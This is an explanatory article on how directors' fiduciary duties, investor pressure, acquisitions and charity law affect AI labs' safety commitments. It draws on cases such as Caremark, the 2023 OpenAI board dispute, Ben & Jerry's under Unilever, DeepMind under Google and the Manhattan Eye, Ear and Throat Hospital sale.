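The shareholder would normally first have to ask the board to bring the claim, or show that too many directors had conflicts to consider it fairly. Then, under the business judgment rule, a court would let the spending stand if it had any rational business purpose, such as attracting cautious customers like banks, unless the shareholder had facts suggesting a conflict of interest, an uninformed decision or bad faith. The judge would not ask whether spending $1 billion would have worked just as well.

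The directors could lose this protection if the minutes record that they don't expect the extra $1.5 billion ever to benefit the company, even in the long run, and are spending it only to protect the public. The shareholder could then argue that they knowingly gave up the company's interests for someone else's, which is a form of bad faith. Directors may have generous motives as long as they also expect some benefit to the business. Directors who expect no benefit can't honestly claim one, but at an AI lab they will usually expect some.

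OpenAI and Anthropic are PBCs, so their directors can be more open and give public safety as a reason in itself for the spending.

### Fiduciary duties that favour safety

Cutting safety work can itself expose directors to a lawsuit. In the 1996 Caremark case, the Court of Chancery said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that would alert them if the company was breaking the law. Shareholders rarely win these cases. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission Critical Subjects* quotes the courts' description of Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

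One shareholder got further by suing after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead and treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. The complaint suggested that Blue Bell's board had no system for monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019).

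A judge could easily say the same about dangerous models at an AI lab. If investors persuaded the directors to close the only team that reported such dangers to the board, the directors might face a Caremark claim. Because that claim would allege disloyalty, the usual certificate clause would not protect them from damages. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that directors can be exposed to this personal liability even at companies that only adopt someone else's AI tool, and even before the tool is in use.

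Strine recommends a separate board committee for the main risks of a company's industry, because audit committees are already busy with financial compliance. A lab with such a committee would find it harder to cut testing without the directors noticing.

But Caremark requires directors to monitor risks and does not set a safety budget. If a lab's directors hear that proper testing takes six months and allow only two, they have probably met the duty. Courts are also reluctant to apply the duty to business risks that involve no lawbreaking. For this reason, the Court of Chancery in 2009 dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages.

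The duty is stricter once a safety commitment has the force of law. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners, and shareholders accused the board of letting managers put production ahead of safety rules. In the 2011 Massey case, the Court of Chancery said directors may not choose to break the law even if they think it will be profitable.

California's frontier AI law sets a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its published safety framework. A lab might earn $500 million by releasing a model early in breach of its framework. Under the reasoning in Massey, the directors could not justify the breach on the grounds that the profit would far exceed the fine. But the California law allows a lab to weaken its framework, so investors could still press the directors to do that before the release.

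### Shareholders who own the whole market

Many investors would lose money if an AI lab caused a disaster, because they own shares in hundreds of other companies. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in a lab and $99 billion in other investments. Releasing a risky model would raise the lab's value by 10%, giving the fund $100 million. But if the release also has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the value of the fund's other investments by 20%, its expected loss on them is $198 million (0.01 × 0.20 × $99 billion). The fund would be better off if the lab waited.

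A Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, asked the Court of Chancery to make directors consider such losses. He accused Meta's directors of making money for the company at the expense of the whole economy. He argued that a duty to shareholders must include the effect of a company's decisions on their other investments, because most shareholders are diversified. Institutions held about 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares.

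In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Judge Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can say so in its certificate of incorporation. Without such a clause, the pension fund can't use fiduciary duty to make an ordinary lab wait.

The ruling leaves directors free to reduce harm to others when they see a benefit to their own company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the outcome unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording could cast doubt on this freedom.

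### How investors can press without suing

Investors have no duty to keep funding a lab. If a lab spends $1 billion a month and has nine months of cash left, its directors will soon need to raise more. In return for funding, the next investor can ask for a faster release or a smaller testing budget, much as OpenAI's backers made part of their money conditional on its restructuring. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss on how venture capitalists can use this kind of staged funding to make safety a lower priority at a startup.

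Venture capitalists often take board seats too. A director chosen by an investor owes the same legal duties as every other director. But venture funds expect one or two huge successes to pay for many failures, which gives the people they appoint a reason to favour risky strategies.

A computing supplier can have even more influence, because a lab can't train models without chips. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly came as cloud computing credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively stop the company's work.

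Employees who own shares may also push for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can sell or complain, but superstakeholders can also stop the company from working.

The chapter builds on a 2017 theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social goals over time. A shareholder might be willing to pay $10,000 to stop an unsafe release but stand to lose $500 by refusing a takeover bid. If their shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth about $1 to them, so they sell. Boards know this and may drop costly social goals before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales also thought that many directors wrongly believe they have a duty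 to maximise shareholder value, so a mistake about the law can have the same effect as a real legal duty.

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but not from superstakeholders. Its main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

### How OpenAI's staff and Microsoft brought back Sam Altman

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board.

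On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day. The directors gave few details, and many employees were shocked.

The employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of the sale, and some considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale closed three months later and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year before.

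By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and assured the rest of OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

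Microsoft took a central part in the negotiations. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can harm both investors and the mission itself. They note that some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

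It is unclear whether the dispute was mainly about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the episode is better evidence of who could overrule the board than of investors forcing a cut in safety work.

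### Did fiduciary duty force the board to give in?

No fiduciary duty to investors required the board to bring Altman back. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Reuters reported that some investors in the business were considering a lawsuit, but they would have struggled to show that the board owed them a profit. Usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties.

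The law allowed the directors to change their minds. They could reasonably have decided that OpenAI would be no use to humanity without its researchers, especially if they continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no control. The directors could perhaps also have refused to give in, though they would have needed good reasons for letting the charity's most valuable asset collapse. Microsoft's directors were in a simpler position because hiring OpenAI's staff would plainly have helped Microsoft's shareholders.

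This fits the amoral drift argument but doesn't prove it. Employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision nobody had properly explained, and they would have had those reasons even if they had owned no shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of their motives is speculative. It also concludes that PBC status would probably not have saved the board, which seems right, since section 365 protects directors from lawsuits but not from employees resigning.

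The chapter suggests paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Someone also has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from its mission would be a poor judge. Another idea is for a lab to borrow cheaply from lenders who share its goals, on terms that turn the debt into shares if the lab abandons those goals. The prospect of dilution would give existing owners a reason to keep the lab to its goals, but few lenders would be willing to lend as much as AI labs need.

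### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a major safety commitment without a sale or a court order. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version of the policy dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that some of the strongest protections would need action by governments or the whole industry. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks and its plans to reduce them.

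Fried and Reiter make a similar point about mission guardians, arguing that one or two cautious firms do society little good because competitors will rush to take the profitable opportunities those firms give up. But Anthropic is a leading developer, so its decision to carry on also gives its competitors a reason not to stop.

Investors could not have used fiduciary duty to force this change. Anthropic was already a PBC, so the safe harbour in section 365(b) would probably have protected its board if the board had kept the promise. But the promise was a company policy, so the board could change it without a shareholder vote. No investor is publicly known to have demanded the change. Competition may have made a demand unnecessary, since a lab that paused alone would risk losing the customers and funding it needed to keep operating.

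## What happened to such promises when mission-led companies were bought?

A company that buys all of a mission-led business can usually drop the business's promises unless someone outside the buyer's control has the right to enforce them. Ben & Jerry's got unusually strong protection when Unilever bought it in 2000. Its independent directors kept real influence for two decades, but by early 2026 they had all left the board. In 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to agree to an ethics board and a ban on military use, but neither seems to have restrained Google for long. More recently, large technology companies have hired AI startups' leaders and licensed their technology without buying the startups.

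### Why a subsidiary's directors serve its parent

In 1986 the pipeline company Panhandle Eastern was about to give its shareholders the stock of its subsidiary Anadarko, an oil and gas producer. Before it did, Anadarko's board, which Panhandle still controlled, revised contracts between the two companies in Panhandle's favour. Anadarko sued once it was independent.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Panhandle in Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern (1988). It held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary only have to manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". Anadarko's directors therefore owed no fiduciary duties to its prospective shareholders.

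This rule matters for a lab whose testing promise is only a policy. Before a takeover, the lab's directors can defend testing as good for the lab's long-term profits. Afterwards, the parent is the only shareholder, so if it wants the testing to stop, the directors can't justify refusing by citing other shareholders' interests. They still can't break the law, and the lab must still honor its contracts.

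### Did the law force Ben & Jerry's to sell?

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, in Vermont in 1978 and took it public in 1984. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and several larger companies wanted to buy it. Unilever won in April 2000 with an offer of $43.60 a share, or about $326 million.

Ben & Jerry's directors probably had no legal duty to accept the takeover offer regardless of its effect on the company's social mission, although supporters of benefit corporations often say they did. Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont corporation, so Delaware's Revlon duty did not govern it. Fried and Reiter point out that Vermont also had a constituency statute from 1998, which let directors of public companies conclude that the company was better off independent. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz argued in 2012 that the board also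 had strong takeover defences. The founders had shares with extra votes, although the board could have ended those voting rights.

The law probably allowed the directors to refuse to sell, but they had reasons to fear losing in court. Shareholders had sued to push them towards the highest price, and no court had tested the Vermont statute in a case like this. They may have sold because of that fear, or because they thought the law was stricter than it was.

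### What Unilever agreed to

According to a court filing by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the company's charity, Unilever told its chief counsel to work with Ben & Jerry's on a governance structure that would protect the company's mission and set Unilever's bid apart from the others.

Under the agreement, Ben & Jerry's became a subsidiary with an eleven-seat board, and Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of these directors could ask for one of them to be removed. Vermont law allowed this because it lets the shareholders of a closely held company divide up the board's usual powers by agreement.

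| Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|
| Had primary responsibility for the social mission, including eleven listed priorities such as opposing growth hormones in milk | Ran finances and operations, and kept every power not given to the board |
| Could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand | Appointed the chief executive, after consulting board members |
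| Decided where the company's charitable money went | Owned all the shares |

The arrangement worked fairly well for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says Unilever agreed to keep the factory open after the board objected that closing it would devastate the local economy.

### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The company's independent directors decided to end sales in the occupied territories, and in July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a promise to the announcement, without the directors' approval, that the company would stay in Israel "through a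 different arrangement".

Unilever publicly recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission, but it came under heavy pressure. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Avi Zinger, Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, and gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. The directors argued that Unilever had taken away their control of the brand. Unilever said it had the right to make the deal, presumably because it controlled the company's finances and operations. A judge refused to suspend the deal, and the two sides settled in December 2022, so no court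 decided who was right.

An AI lab could have the same problem if its buyer gave an independent board power over "safety" and kept power over "operations", because most major decisions about releasing a model would involve both.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

The settlement soon led to another lawsuit. In November 2024 the independent directors accused Unilever of blocking Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza and withholding money it had agreed to pay. They later also accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump and removing a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

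In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit. Jerry Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September after 47 years, saying Unilever had stifled the company's independence (Chapman 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*). In December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares.

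During the spin-off, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year limit, which counted years already served, made three independent directors ineligible, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had left by January 2026, and that the remaining two were linked to Magnum and Unilever. The agreement had protected directors from removal, but Magnum got the same result by changing who was eligible to serve. Unilever says this was a lawful use of the company's rules, while the directors call it a purge, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

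On 21 August 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He accepted that the merger agreement gave the board authority over parts of the business, but held that the independent directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He ruled that the foundation couldn't sue for the company either.

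The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and can sue in their own names over the missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

This ruling may be the most useful part of the story for an AI lab. The board had a written mission and a majority of the seats, and the merger agreement let Ben & Jerry's seek an injunction if Unilever broke the agreement. But Unilever controlled the company that held that right. A lab's safety board could be in the same position if only the lab can enforce the buyer's promises.

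Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its foundation. The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech, according to ESG Dive. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly and was undermining the mission's independence, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

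Mittal is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of being abusive to colleagues, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### Can mission guardians make things worse?

Mission guardians are people whom investors did not appoint and who can put a company's mission ahead of profit. Their critics usually say they do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes this view, and the legal scholars Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic".

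Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little but argue that they can also do too much. Investors can't remove them, and nobody can pay them for results, because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore take risks that hurt both investors and the guardians' own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but Avi Zinger, its Israeli licensee, ended up with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but he returned, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left.

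Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. At the third, Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter leave out Patagonia and Mozilla, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities want them to make money. These exclusions are reasonable, but two failures among three companies can't show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians will always cause harm, and they acknowledge that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

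Their evidence of harm to Unilever's investors is weaker than it first appears. They write that around the time of the announcement, Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value and released disappointing results. A news report they cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement the next year, but the Reuters headline they cite linked his departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The states' decisions to sell Unilever securities are much easier to trace to the boycott.

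It is also debatable whether the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger kept selling the ice cream, but under its Hebrew and Arabic names, and Unilever gave up its profits from those sales. The directors failed largely because Unilever could override them. That supports the usual criticism that guardians are too weak at least as well as it supports the claim that they are too strong.

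Dismantling a mission may also hurt investors. NorthStar, an impact investor, complained that Magnum had dismantled Ben & Jerry's social mission, which NorthStar considers the source of the brand's value (Fortune, 2026).

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) took a more favourable view of the independent board. Van den Hoek found that giving independent directors a majority of the seats had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises. But she was writing months before Magnum changed the bylaws. Her ranking may still be right, since the board kept its influence for two decades, but the directors' seats depended on eligibility rules that could be changed.

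Fried and Reiter acknowledge that harm to investors doesn't by itself mean a guardian has failed. If an AI lab's guardians blocked a model that would have caused a disaster, they might cost investors billions and still have done their job. It would be more worrying if the model's developers then left to build it at a company with no guardians. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that a governance arrangement has to work over the long term, including under successors who are less agreeable than the current leaders.

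### What Google promised DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a private AI lab in London, for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the terms included an ethics committee and a ban on using the lab's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind's founders and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement". Under the agreement, an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) that DeepMind built. Google never announced who sat on the board. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell who could enforce it, whether it had an end date or whether the parties later changed it.

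DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get more independence from Google. They wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, arguing that a single company should not control the powerful technology they were developing. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks, and that a committee made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

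DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent cancelled £1.1 billion of its debt. Google also owned all its shares, so the founders could not take the company with them if they resigned.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In May 2024, nearly 200 of the lab's employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with militaries, according to Time magazine. In its public AI principles of 2018, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That December, the US Defense Department chose Google's Gemini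 as the first model on its new AI platform for staff.

It's unclear whether Google broke the 2014 agreement, because its exact wording is unknown and the founders may have agreed to change it. But these events suggest a weakness in any promise a buyer makes only to a company's founders. The founders become the buyer's employees, and may come to share its views or decide an argument isn't worth having. ARM's British workers were better protected for a time because SoftBank had made its promise under rules that an outside regulator enforced.

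Google DeepMind has a safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which describes dangerous abilities to test for and how Google plans to respond to them. Google wrote it in 2024, ten years after buying the lab, and can revise it. But California's frontier AI law now obliges Google to follow it, regardless of the terms of the 2014 deal.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

Since 2024, several large technology companies have obtained most of what they wanted from an AI startup without buying it. They pay to license the startup's technology and hire its founders and leading researchers. The startup usually passes much of the money on to its investors.

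- **Inflection (March 2024).** Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million and hired most of the staff, including the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind.
- **Character.AI (August 2024).** Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion and hired the two founders and about 30 of the chatbot company's 130 or so employees.
- **Windsurf (July 2025).** Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion and hired the chief executive and some of the researchers behind its coding tool, after a planned sale to OpenAI fell through. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days.

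The licences were non-exclusive, so the startup could keep using its technology and license it to others. This has legal advantages for the buyer. Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, but a startup that grants a non-exclusive licence can argue that it still owns its assets. Many startups' certificates of incorporation treat an exclusive licence of nearly everything they own as a sale that entitles investors to be paid, but don't mention non-exclusive licences.

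| | Cash merger | Licence and hiring deal |
|---|---|---|
| Must shareholders vote? | Yes | Usually not under Delaware's statute, though investors may have vetoes by contract |
| Does an ordinary company's board have to get the best price? | Yes | Probably not, because control of the company doesn't change |
| Who has the technology afterwards? | The buyer | Both companies |
| Whom do the startup's old safety promises bind? | The startup, which the buyer now owns | The startup, which may have lost the people who build its models |

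A founder who negotiates the licence while arranging a job with the buyer still has a conflict of interest, and shareholders could ask a court to review whether the deal was fair. They have less reason to sue if the deal pays them well. Delaware's courts don't appear to have ruled on one of these deals, so a judge could still decide that a particular licence was really a sale.

In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger it could investigate, even though Microsoft had not formally acquired the company. It cleared the deal because it found no serious threat to competition, and its test did not include safety.

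Inflection is the clearest example of what can happen to the safety promises. It was a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it had promised the White House that it would test its models before release. The Microsoft deal left its legal form and that promise in place, but Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses and stopped competing to build the most advanced models. In May 2024, two months after the deal, it joined other companies in promising to publish a safety framework, but it does not appear to have published one. Its former researchers went to work under the policies of Microsoft, which was not bound by Inflection's promises.

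Character.AI became more cautious after its founders left, but mainly under pressure from lawsuits. Families accused its chatbots of contributing to teenagers' suicides and other harm, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them. The families also sued Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against it. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A firm that hires a company's founders without buying the company may therefore still face claims over the company's products.

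Windsurf offers little evidence either way, since it sold coding software and had no well-known safety commitments.

A lab's directors could write safety terms into the licence, for example by requiring the buyer to run the same tests as the lab before releasing any model based on its technology. The directors of a public benefit corporation could accept a lower fee in return. But these terms would cover only the licensed technology, and the buyer might build its next model without it. The directors also can't stop researchers from leaving. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a buyer that can't get a licence on terms it likes can still try to hire the team.

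## Must a nonprofit that controls a lab sell to the highest bidder?

A nonprofit that controls an AI lab does not have to sell it to the highest bidder. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors' duty is to pursue its charitable purpose, so they can refuse any price if keeping the lab serves that purpose better. But if they transfer the lab to private owners, they have to get fair value for it. If they have turned down a bid, they may find it hard to justify accepting less from someone else. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in February 2025, when a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

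### What a charity's directors owe

In a charitable trust, trustees hold property for a purpose that benefits the public, such as education or the relief of poverty, rather than for particular people. Most American charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, are instead corporations run by directors. Courts ordinarily apply similar principles to both, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008), a study of a failed attempt to sell the chocolate maker Hershey.

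If an ordinary company's directors do badly, shareholders can sue them, vote them out or sell to a bidder. A charity has no owners with a financial reason to watch its directors, so the state attorney general watches them on the public's behalf. Attorneys general can sue over a breach of duty, and many can also investigate charities and must be a party to lawsuits about them. The people a charity helps usually can't sue. Klick and Sitkoff write that most attorneys general assign few or no lawyers to charities and tend to act only when a scandal reaches the news.

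Some courts say that a charity's directors have a duty of obedience, a duty to stay faithful to its stated purpose. An ordinary company can switch from ice cream to software because software is more profitable, but a charity founded to run a hospital can't switch to another cause just because it would bring in more money.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. But the court judged their decisions by the rules for company directors, which are more forgiving than the rules for trustees.

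Charities also have to get fair value when their assets pass to private owners. Without this rule, insiders could buy a charity's business cheaply and keep wealth that donations and tax exemptions had helped to create. An attorney general can sue to stop such a deal, and federal tax law penalises insiders who profit from one.

Directors seeking fair value would favour the highest price, but the nonprofit's purpose may favour a lower bidder or no sale. Suppose a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe owns all of a lab. One buyer offers $6 billion and a binding promise to keep testing every model, and another offers $6.6 billion without the promise. The nonprofit would spend the money on its purpose, so the directors must decide whether an extra $600 million of safety research would do more good than the promised testing. If it wouldn't, they should take the lower bid. They could also refuse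 both if they thought no buyer's promise was as reliable as their own control.

The answer depends partly on how the nonprofit's founders worded its purpose. If the purpose is to run a lab that tests its models, selling the lab looks like abandoning that purpose. If the purpose is to make sure AI benefits humanity, the directors can more easily argue that selling the lab and giving away the proceeds would serve the purpose just as well.

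### The hospital that wanted to sell its buildings

The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a nonprofit founded in 1869, was one of the best specialist hospitals in the United States. In January 1999 it received an unexpected offer for its site from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital. The Manhattan hospital's board hired an investment bank that would earn 1% of the price if a sale went through. The bank advised that the hospital's business was worthless but its land was valuable.

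By July the board had several offers to compare:

| Bidder | Offer | What would happen to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan Kettering and a property developer | $41 million for the buildings | It would close |
| Mount Sinai | $27.5 million for the empty buildings, or roughly $5–11 million for the working hospital | It would close, or Mount Sinai would commit to running it for no more than two or three years |
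| Continuum | No purchase price, but five years of cover for losses and up to $10 million of investment, later raised to $15 million | It would stay open under a new board |
| Lenox Hill | At least $3 million a year for ten years | It would stay open, and the old board would run a foundation with the spare buildings |

The board chose the $41 million. It planned to close the hospital and spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city. New York law required a court to approve the sale, and the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed it.

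In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Judge Bernard Fried refused to approve the hospital's proposed sale. The statute required the hospital to show that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote its purposes, and it failed to show either. The board had priced the land but ignored the value of a working hospital with a famous name, even though other hospitals were willing to spend millions to keep it open. The board had also settled on a new mission only after deciding to sell, and it did not commission a study of the proposed clinics until the state health department asked for one.

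The judge wrote that the duty of obedience requires a board to try to preserve the nonprofit's original mission, and that turning away from that mission should be an "option of last resort". He also thought the board had confused saving the hospital with keeping its own seats, since Continuum's offer would have required the directors to resign.

The hospital had agreed in its contract to repay up to $800,000 of the developer's expenses if the court refused approval. In *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp* (2004), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed a ruling against the developer's claim. A lab's nonprofit should be careful about what it promises a buyer before regulators have approved the deal.

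This is the most useful precedent for a lab with a safety mission, because the judge considered the sale's effect on the mission as well as the price. A nonprofit that sold its lab for a high price and then announced a programme of AI education grants would be open to the same criticism. But the decision comes from a trial court applying a New York statute. Delaware does not appear to generally require court approval of such sales, so the attorney general would probably have to bring a challenge. The hospital's purpose was also narrower than OpenAI's, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. And the case concerned a board that wanted to sell, so it is weaker evidence of what a court would do if a board refused.

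### What regulators wanted from health insurers

In the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it owed charity nothing because the nonprofit parent still existed, but state regulators eventually disagreed. When Blue Cross completed the conversion in 1996, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

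OpenAI's history resembles the Californian case in one respect. A valuable business grew inside a nonprofit, and investors later wanted to loosen or remove the nonprofit's control. The Californian case supports the view that such a nonprofit must receive the full value of what it gives up, even if the founders call the change a restructuring.

But the regulators accepted money, which the foundations spent on health projects, and didn't require anyone to keep running a nonprofit insurer. That may be reasonable in health care, since $3 billion buys a lot of treatment and patients can find other insurers. It would work less well for a safety mission, because a foundation with billions of dollars could pay for research and lobbying but couldn't order the lab's new owners to delay a dangerous model.

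Some officials later required more than a fair price. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked the $1.37 billion sale of CareFirst, another nonprofit insurer, to WellPoint. He found that the price was too low and that the board had neglected its nonprofit mission.

### Why Hershey's trustees gave up their sale

The Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania houses and teaches needy children. In 2002 the charitable trust that pays for it owned about a third of Hershey's shares and controlled 77% of the votes. Those shares made up more than half of the trust's wealth, so its trustees decided to sell them to reduce risk. When the news came out on 25 July, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

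The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. His office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify, but he now asked a local court to stop them from committing to a sale, because a buyer might close factories and cut jobs in the town of Hershey. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public through its purpose, in this case the school, and not through the jobs its investments support. The trust's founding document let them sell and gave them no responsibility for the local economy.

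The judge sided with Fisher on 4 September and temporarily barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale. He reasoned that an attorney general may ask whether a charity's decision harms the wider public, even if the charity's own rules allow that decision. He also pointed out that the school already had more income than it needed.

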